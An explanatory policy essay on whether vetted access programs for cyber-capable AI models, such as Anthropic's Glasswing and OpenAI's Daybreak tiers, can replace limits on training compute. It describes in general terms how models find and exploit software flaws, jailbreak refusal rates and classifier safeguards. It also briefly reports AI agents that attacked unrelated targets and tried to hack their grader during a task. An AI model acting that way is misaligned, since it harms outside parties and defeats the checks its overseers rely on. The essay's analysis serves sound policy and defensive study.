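# Vetted access to AI models for cybersecurity as an alternative to limiting training compute

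## How AI models find software flaws, and where that ability can be controlled

Vetted access programs for cybersecurity give users who pass an AI developer's checks a model, or a version of a model, that other users cannot have. The American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have run such programs since early 2026. Their strongest models can find flaws in software and write code that breaks in through them, which helps both defenders and attackers of computer systems. A rival proposal would intervene earlier, by limiting the computing power that developers may use to train a model. How far vetted access could replace such a limit depends on how a flaw turns into an attack and who can stop it along the way.

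The AI models discussed here are programs whose behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and users send requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute limit would forbid training above a set number of FLOP, such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). It is much stricter than a threshold, which lets developers train above the set number but gives them duties such as testing or reporting.

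### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In 2003 a programmer working on the Linux kernel, the core software that controls access to a machine's resources, reserved 112 bytes of memory in its NFS server, which shares files between computers on a network. The server uses this space to store certain replies so that it can resend them if a client repeats a request. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reproduces the programmer's note, which said that 112 bytes was enough for the largest reply the server then had to keep and that support for file locks would come "soon". Developers later added lock support without enlarging the space. When the server refuses a lock request, its reply can include an owner ID of up to 1,024 bytes (AI Beat, 2026). An attacker who controls two client machines can trigger a reply that overflows the reserved space, and can then read or corrupt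 the kernel's memory over the network without an account on the server.

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to break a program's security. This one went unnoticed through two decades of audits and automated scans before Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found it with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Until then it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about and so have had no time to fix. This kind of search helps attackers as much as defenders, and a criminal who ran it would have found the same flaw.

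Someone then has to check that the finding is real, which is more work for defenders than for attackers. Carlini held back several hundred further candidate flaws in the kernel because he had not yet confirmed them and did not want to send the maintainers "potential slop". An attacker needs only one flaw that works and can discard the rest without harming his reputation.

An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Writing one is often harder than finding the flaw, since a bug that only crashes a program is far from giving an attacker control of the machine. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious and to decide what to fix first. But models probably help attackers most at this step, because few people used to have the skill. Anthropic said that engineers with no formal security training asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to look overnight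 for flaws that would let an outsider run commands on a machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

Reporting and patching flaws are defensive work. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Models can draft the report and the patch, but they also raise false alarms. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a project to repair widely used open-source software, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed every issue by hand before sending it to a maintainer. They reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity, and the maintainers made the final decisions on patches and disclosure. Maintainers can respond quickly to a good report. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, fixed a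 cluster of privately reported issues almost immediately. Linux's maintainers have also patched the NFS flaw.

A patch protects only the machines that install it, and its publication shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can regain the advantage after it is released. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Mythos took 31 minutes in one of Anthropic's tests to write an exploit for a Windows kernel vulnerability that was already public, which is less time than most organizations need to test and install an update on all their machines.

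### The same request from an owner and an intruder

Suppose a company asks a model to find a flaw in the program that runs its payment server, and to prove the flaw is real by exploiting it. This is routine security testing, and it is lawful because the company consents to an attack on its own system. An intruder can send the same request, word for word, but he commits a crime once he uses the answer to enter the server without the company's permission. The text of the request doesn't show whether the company has given permission.

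Security professionals call this kind of task dual-use. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes testing models on almost exactly this task. The model gets a body of code and an open-ended instruction to find vulnerabilities in it. It earns points for severe and actionable flaws, a working demonstration, and a well-written report. An intruder would want all of these except the report.

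A developer that sees only the text of such requests must serve both senders or refuse both. Refusing both blocks legitimate work that the model could do. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reported results from an OpenAI benchmark of requests about exploit chains, getting around logins and gaining higher privileges. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% of the requests, while the version for vetted users completed 95%. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on a later model, GPT-6 Astra, would also stop some legitimate repair work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

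Proof of ownership does little to distinguish legitimate users from attackers when the software is open source. Anyone may study the Linux kernel on their own machine, so someone who asks an AI model to find flaws in it has usually done nothing wrong yet. The model's developer has to judge what that person is likely to do with the answer.

### What the best models can do

In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in breaking into practice systems. By November a successor scored 76%. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) took these figures from OpenAI's own report. In 2026 the advance extended from exercises to real software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero at developing exploits on its own, but the later Mythos Preview could do so without human help when researchers gave it suitable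 supporting software.

The clearest measure from late 2026 is a single run against the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, describes an automated pipeline in which agents search the code for vulnerabilities, confirm them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them, and write patches. The run dealt with 948 vulnerabilities for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 each according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. All 948 came with working exploits, and 588 were previously unknown, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. The run used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. With the same research setup, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates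 It Critical* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity.

The Linux exploits let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it ("root"), so an outside attacker would first need another way in. GPT-6 Cyber also still fails often. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, up from 32.1% for its predecessor. Counts of Linux flaws are a poor guide to danger because, as TechSpot noted, most flaws on the public list are low-priority or sit in obsolete drivers and abandoned features.

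### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI grades its models' cyber abilities under its own rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The rules concern "severe harm", which means harm that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

A model rates High if it removes the bottlenecks that now keep cyberattacks from growing in scale. It can do that in either of two ways: by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. Critical is the top level, and again either of two abilities is enough. One is to find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them with no human involved. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened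 target from nothing more than a general goal. (A hardened system is one whose makers have added defenses against this sort of attack.)

Two of OpenAI's models illustrate the difference between its High and Critical ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, was tested on Firefox and on Chromium, the code underlying Google's Chrome browser. It found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but OpenAI reported that it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Astra did produce complete attacks by itself. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an assessment in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening one web file let the attacker run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to root. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI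 rated Critical, and GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating.

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model outside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The 2025 version of the framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. But when OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra after tests in early August, it paused only the internal activities that didn't meet its new security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was rewriting the framework later that month, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It released Astra on September 3, after concluding that its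 safeguards brought the risk low enough.

A Critical rating therefore requires OpenAI to satisfy itself that its safeguards are good enough, but does not ban training or release. The rating also depends on tests of a model that is at least partly trained, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it begins.

### Where control can act

A model acquires its ability to find flaws during **training**, along with its general programming skill. A compute limit acts at this stage and requires no judgment about individual users, because it would withhold the stronger model from everyone, including defenders.

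**Storage of the weights.** A trained model's weights are stored in files, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's checks on users and requests. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

**Release.** The developer chooses whether to keep a model in-house, host it for customers or publish the weights. Nobody can recall weights once they are published. Even a model that never leaves the company needs controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and outside release as separate stages, and its controls start with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for models still under study.

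The host of a model can control each user's access by giving different people different versions of it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but the public gets Fable with its safeguards on, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers gets Mythos with some of them lifted. Vetted access programs use this kind of control. They establish who is making a request and with what permission, which the text of the request leaves out.

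Vetted access programs also control individual requests, since approval seldom lets a user ask for anything. A misuse classifier is a separate automated system that screens requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In Fable 5, the safeguards pass risky requests to a weaker model, which answers instead. Users try to get around safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers or later review of the traffic would have to catch the rest, about one in twelve. OpenAI also has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

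**The software under attack.** Once a flaw is patched on a machine, attackers can't exploit it there, whichever model they have. Patching is the only control that still works against someone with stolen weights or an equally capable open-weight model, but it takes time because maintainers must write the fixes and millions of users must install them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use the new models to fix software before attackers have equally good ones.

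## The argument that controlling access can replace a compute limit

People who defend vetted access programs may be making any of three claims. The replacement claim is that the programs make a compute limit unnecessary, because if only vetted users can get a model's most dangerous cyber abilities, it doesn't matter how much compute went into training it. The complement claim is that access programs and limits on training serve different purposes, so it makes sense to have both. The stopgap claim is that the programs keep attackers from having the best models for a while, which gives defenders time to repair their software. If attackers get an equally good model after a year, the replacement claim becomes hard to defend, but the stopgap claim still holds as long as defenders have patched the important software by then.

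### Who holds each claim

Nobody prominent appears to argue outright that controlling access can replace a compute limit. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the American think tank the International Center for Law & Economics, comes closest. It argues that whether adversaries can ever obtain computing power matters less than whether deployed systems are hard to misuse and easy to monitor. But it criticizes export controls rather than a limit on everyone's training, and making systems hard to misuse and monitoring them cover much more than vetting users.

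Some of OpenAI's reasoning also suggests that access controls could replace a compute limit. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) holds that cyber risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. In April, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for broad release of its current models and expected versions of those safeguards to suffice for the next, more powerful models. It also expected later models to need "more expansive defenses", so it did not claim that access controls would always be enough. It came closer to treating them as a replacement when it later trained and released Astra, a model with a Critical rating, relying on its safeguards.

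Anthropic and OpenAI mostly describe their vetted access programs as a way to gain time. Anthropic's program, Project Glasswing, gives selected organizations access to its Mythos models. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the present lead temporary and says cyber-capable AI will "almost certainly" become available worldwide.

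The heads of both companies have since also asked for slower or limited growth in capability, so they support something like the complement claim. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of building better AI. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far models may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up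 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

These proposals concern how capable models become and how fast. A compute limit is a different rule, though it could help enforce them. The proposals are also motivated more by fear of losing control of AI systems than by fear of human hackers.

### Structured access

The idea behind vetted access predates models that can break into computers. It goes back to *Structured Access* (2022) by Toby Shevlane, who was then at the University of Oxford. Shevlane observed that a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Publishing the weights gives people both, but a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can let people use the model without letting them copy it.

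Shevlane argued that publishing only part of the information about a model doesn't work, because users end up with either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found substitute code online could then use the model without restriction, while the rest couldn't use it at all.

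Structured access relies on two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. The developer can train them into the model or build them into the access procedure, for example by vetting users, offering tiers of access or capping requests. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove its restrictions, or from building a copy without them. These controls are much easier to enforce when the developer hosts the model. The developer can then also monitor use and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

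The main objection to controlling access is that it concentrates power in AI developers, who have a commercial interest in their own decisions and may not have to answer for them. Shevlane raised this objection and replied that governments could set the rules for access, as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. He added that publishing the weights would let everyone use a model as they like but give nobody a say in how others use it. He also argued that free availability often helps those who already have power. Anyone can own handcuffs, for example, but they are mainly useful to the police. These are good arguments against open release, but they do little to justify a program whose rules the developer writes alone, because Shevlane's own remedy is for outsiders to govern access.

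Structured access also covers only the developer's own models. Another company can train an equally good model independently and publish it.

### Adaptation or nonproliferation

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, addressed the spread of dangerous AI models in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, here means keeping such models away from malicious people indefinitely. Its supporters would track advanced chips, secure model weights and build safeguards into the models.

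Toner agrees that such people could use AI to do catastrophic harm, but thinks that indefinite nonproliferation would be both ineffective and a threat to freedom. Although training the best model keeps getting more expensive, the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. She writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip just a couple of years later. A government that wants to keep hackers from reaching a fixed level of ability must therefore watch more people and more computers every year. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

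The same reasoning counts against a compute limit whose only purpose is to stop hackers. Models trained under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP can still become more capable over time, because better training methods get more out of the same compute. Toner makes an exception for policies aimed at the frontier, such as restricting who can build the largest computing clusters, which she finds more realistic. She also says her argument doesn't cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

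Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when an ability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes widely available. During this time, governments could help infrastructure operators change their security practices, encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best models, and plan for recovery from large attacks. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already urged adaptation as a complement to controls on which systems developers build and how these spread. Toner also supports limited nonproliferation to make the buffer longer. Vetted access fits this plan well because it lets defenders use the new ability while attackers are delayed, but it is a stopgap because the delay is temporary.

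The main objection to relying on adaptation is that the buffer may be too short. Toner concedes that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and she is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances very fast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier.

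Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Resilience means the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Their best example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long been far better than unaided people at finding flaws, and anyone can download one. Defenders still had the advantage, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting access to AI models may help in the short run. However, they think strict nonproliferation would require licenses for new models and limits on open-weight ones, and that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it.

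A supporter of compute limits can argue instead that a short buffer is a reason to slow developers down, for example if defenders need two years and will get only six months. This argument works for abilities that no model has yet. For an ability that the leading models already have, a limit gives defenders more time only if it is set below the compute that other developers need to catch up.

### Measures that resemble vetted access

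Refusals that apply to every user are a separate measure from vetted access, because they don't depend on who is asking. Lawfare contrasts two releases from spring 2026: Anthropic gave Mythos only to a select few, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to all customers with safeguards and let people in security jobs verify their identity to have these relaxed. For GPT-5.5, only the relaxation of safeguards counts as vetted access. An outsider with a good jailbreak might get dangerous help from GPT-5.5, but not from Mythos, which he can't access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as moving from restricting what models do toward verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

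Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, can also check their customers. These checks show who is renting chips and how many, which could help enforce a compute limit by revealing large training runs, but they don't show whether a customer's request to a model is part of an authorized security test. An AI developer also can't always rely on a cloud provider's checks in place of its own. OpenAI warns that it may know less about who is using its models and why when customers reach them through another company's platform, and that it may restrict its permissive models there.

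Export controls are government rules on what may go abroad or to foreigners, and they can override a developer's choice of users. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department intervened, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Anthropic said the government's export control directive suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access for defenders Anthropic had already vetted. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of June (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026).

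### The seven premises

Since nobody has set out the replacement claim in full, it has to be put together from its parts. Even if it covers only cyberattacks, it needs all of the following:

1. The harm comes from using a model, not from training it.
2. The program can tell defenders from attackers.
3. The developer catches misuse by admitted users before it does serious harm.
4. Defenders turn early access into installed fixes in time.
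5. No comparable model is available outside the program.
6. Those who run the program choose well and answer for their choices.
7. A compute limit would achieve less or cost more.

**Harm from use.** An access program checks outside users, so it can't prevent harm that arises inside the company. A thief might steal the weights, or a model might attack someone during training or testing without any user asking it to. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that rules focused on deployment miss some of the most serious future risks, which may come from companies' internal use. The premise that harm comes from outside use is already not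 strictly true, and the argument would be seriously weakened if such incidents could do major damage and better containment didn't stop them.

The argument assumes that an access program can tell defenders from attackers. A program that can't will either give attackers access or shut out the defenders it is meant to serve. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that the wording of a request is often not enough to tell them apart, so the program also considers who is making the request. Evidence that attackers regularly get in with false identities, or that the checks turn away a large share of genuine defenders, would refute the assumption.

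The argument assumes that developers can catch misuse in time. Identity checks can't rule out that an honest employee later turns to crime or that someone steals an approved account. Monitoring has to catch these cases quickly, because closing an account doesn't take back an exploit that the user has already saved. One missed attack wouldn't disprove the assumption, but it would be false if developers usually learned of serious attacks from the victims.

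**Installed fixes.** Finding flaws early protects people only if the fixes are installed. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. The premise fails if many serious flaws remain unpatched when attackers catch up, or if the fixes reach big technology companies but not hospitals and water utilities.

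The argument depends on there being no comparable model elsewhere, since an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use another company's model. In February, OpenAI expected that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. The premise fails if an outside model is good enough for the attacks that the program is meant to prevent, even if it is weaker than the newest model that requires vetting.

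How long this premise must hold depends on how fast defenders patch. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks' lead might have been enough for Mythos. But stronger models find flaws that earlier ones missed, as OpenAI's Linux runs showed, so defenders need a new head start with each generation.

The argument assumes that whoever controls access will choose recipients well and be accountable for those choices. A program can work as designed and still leave important systems undefended because the developer favored its own customers or allies. OpenAI says it doesn't want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves and promises objective criteria, but it still writes those criteria. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls for shared benchmarks and a more accountable process across the industry. Governments can abuse control over access too.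 The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes concerns that officials could use model reviews and export controls to punish companies that don't do what they want. A record of qualified applicants being refused for commercial or political reasons, with no way to appeal, would show that this assumption is wrong.

Even an excellent access program doesn't make a compute limit unnecessary if the limit would work better and its drawbacks would be acceptable. Those drawbacks could be serious, since a limit would withhold stronger models from everyone. But a limit might also reduce the risk of biological weapons or of losing control of AI, which a cyber access program doesn't address. Evidence that a limit could keep dangerous cyber abilities from attackers for years, with modest drawbacks, would refute the claim that controlling access can replace it.

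The weaker claims don't require evidence that all the harm comes from use, or that a compute limit is a worse policy. The complement claim can also hold if patching is slow and there are some rival models, provided that the program adds some protection to what the limit provides. The stopgap claim depends heavily on fixes being installed, because it assumes that software will be safer when the lead runs out.

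| Premise | Replacement | Complement | Stopgap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm comes from use, not training | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Program tells defenders from attackers | Needed | Needed in part | Needed during the lead |
| Misuse caught before serious harm | Needed | Needed in part | Needed during the lead |
| Fixes installed in time | Needed | Some fixes are enough | Needed |
| No comparable model outside | Needed | Needed in part | Needed until fixes are installed |
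| Good and accountable choices | Needed | Needed in part | Needed during the lead |
| Compute limit achieves less or costs more | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

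## Access tiers: which capabilities go to whom

A vetted access program sorts users into access tiers, which determine the cyber tasks a model will do for them. Staff who sort through security alerts can work in a low tier, while professional testers need a higher one that lets them write exploits and attack live systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both divide their users roughly this way, and their programs resemble a framework that researchers proposed in 2025, before either program existed.

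### Differential access

The researchers proposed a framework called differential access, in which developers shape who gets an AI model's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. They thought developers were restricting abilities that attackers could misuse without considering whether important defenders could handle them safely. Defenders then lack those abilities, while attackers may get similar ones elsewhere.

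A developer can choose among three approaches, depending on how dangerous the model is. Under Promote Access, which suits low-risk abilities, the developer publishes the model or encourages defenders to adopt it through early access and subsidies. Under Manage Access, the developer vets its customers and controls which abilities each can use. This is expensive and slows adoption, so one proposal is to start with defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers. Deny by Default is for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would give any user the offensive power of a state. Only a few defenders get access, but the developer can build weaker tools for everyone else or let vetted researchers work under supervision.

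The choice also depends on the defender's maturity, which is its ability to use a dangerous model securely, and its criticality, which is how much society or other organizations depend on it. The more capable the model, the more mature its users must be. Under Manage Access, security companies, infrastructure operators and software suppliers might get controlled access to a high-risk model, while small businesses and the public would get none.

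An organization's maturity often doesn't match its criticality, so the framework separates "keystone defenders" from critical organizations with low maturity and from less critical "force multipliers". A small hospital matters a great deal to its town but may employ nobody who can safely run a model that writes exploits. An independent researcher may have that skill but run no important systems.

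The researchers sketched four schemes:

- An accelerator gives many startups and established vendors early access and money to build security products for critical infrastructure (Promote Access).
- An authorization scheme lets a large number of well-intentioned hackers use dual-use abilities, such as exploit writing, to make open-source software safer. The developer monitors what they do (Manage Access).
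- A rapid response force brings together a small group of keystone defenders to repair software and try out new abilities (Manage Access).
- A testing service keeps the model with its owner, perhaps a government, which attacks other organizations' systems on their behalf to show them their weaknesses (Deny by Default).

### Project Glasswing and the split between Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's first program was much like the rapid response force. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations and kept it from everyone else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with Google, which develops competing models. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added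 about 150 organizations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. That brought the total to roughly 200, and the new organizations had to meet Anthropic's security criteria, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026).

When Anthropic announced the June expansion, it was not ready to offer these abilities more widely. It wanted safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to let useful work through, and as far as it knew, no developer had them. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with strong but imprecise safeguards that send cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks, Fable made no progress with the classifiers on, although the testers did not try to evade the safeguards. More than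 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to Opus, so most customers lost little. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 the day Fable was released.

Fable and Mythos are one model, so Anthropic can widen or narrow a user's permissions without training anything new. But anyone who gets a request past Fable's classifiers reaches the same underlying model as a Glasswing partner.

### Four classes of cyber request

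When it brought Fable 5 back after the June suspension, Anthropic published the four classes into which its classifiers sort cyber requests.

| Class | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware or ransomware, evading security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges, testing industrial control systems | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it trusts |
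| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

A penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weak points, is in the high-risk class because a request alone doesn't show that the test is authorized. The prohibited class also includes things that defenders do, such as evading security software, which professional testers do regularly. Anthropic blocks this because it thinks attackers would gain far more from it than defenders would.

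Anthropic places finding vulnerabilities in both a high-risk and a low-risk class. It blocks Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but considers it beneficial for Fable to find flaws that many of them can find. The same request can therefore move from the high-risk class to the low-risk one when a competitor releases a better model. This makes sense because a block protects little once attackers can get the same answer elsewhere, but it also means that other companies' releases can weaken Anthropic's restrictions.

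The precautionary blocks affect harmless work too. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers might interrupt the study of malware, which counts as benign, for users outside the company's program for security professionals.

### The three tiers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

That program began with a single level of access, which reduced the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. On October 6, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the program into three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). By early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave these terms:

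- **Defense Access** covers responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real and how serious it is. Individuals can apply, including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** adds penetration testing, exploit writing and the development of offensive tools. (A red team imitates real attackers to test an organization's defenses.) Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users each. The target for a decision is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
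- **Specialized Access** is for authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks, and for research into the most severe techniques. An organization can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Glasswing members move into this tier.

Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for most infrastructure operators, since they mainly need to detect attacks and repair flaws. A company does not qualify for Specialized Access just by running a power grid, for example.

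Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable), physical damage, extortion and election interference. The list isn't exhaustive, but it's shorter than the prohibited class for Fable. It omits malware and the evasion of security software, both of which a red team may need to imitate a real attacker. The higher tiers therefore probably allow some work that Anthropic prohibits for the public.

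In April, only defenders at about 50 chosen organizations could use Mythos. Six months later, an individual researcher with a paid subscription could apply for access after an identity check, though not for exploit writing. This supports the stopgap claim better than the replacement claim, because Anthropic kept the model itself exclusive for only half a year and then relied on restricting what each user could do with it.

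### From Trusted Access for Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI started with a broader group of users. On February 5, 2026, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex, so that trusted security professionals would run into fewer blocks. Researchers who needed a more capable or more permissive model could ask to join a separate invitation-only program.

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it previewed with defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to sample requests across the three levels. One request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary model declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With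 trusted access, the model built a vulnerable demonstration server and an exploit that worked against it.

The next request was to try the exploit by running a harmless command on a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking live targets, broke into a test service and returned details of its operating system. The request gave no evidence of who owned the address or whether the owner had agreed to the test. The account's access level served as a substitute for the owner's permission. An access tier can show that a user is a professional tester, but not that they may attack a particular target. OpenAI acknowledges this gap and wants more confidence about which systems users are targeting, and whether they have authorization, before it broadens access.

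In August OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red, to its cybersecurity program, Daybreak. The program launched in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives approved users models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI requires separate approval for these models, according to its *Daybreak Red*. In its August announcement, OpenAI offered both tiers to individuals as well as organizations, whereas Anthropic reserves exploit writing for organizations.

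The OpenAI benchmark on which the ordinary GPT-5.6 refused almost every request also shows how much difference each tier makes. OpenAI's August announcement gave these results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these tasks because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse them. The increase from 2% to 95% came from using a different model. OpenAI's public users face two barriers, the filters and the model's training, and approval for Blue removes only the filters. The test covers only advanced offensive requests, so the 2% doesn't measure how useful Blue is for ordinary defensive work such as reviewing code or studying malware.

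A model that does not refuse to write an exploit may still fail to produce one that works, so ExploitGym scores give a better idea of skill. OpenAI described its May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber as more permissive but not meant to be much more capable. By the full launch in June, the Cyber version scored 39.5% on ExploitGym and ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

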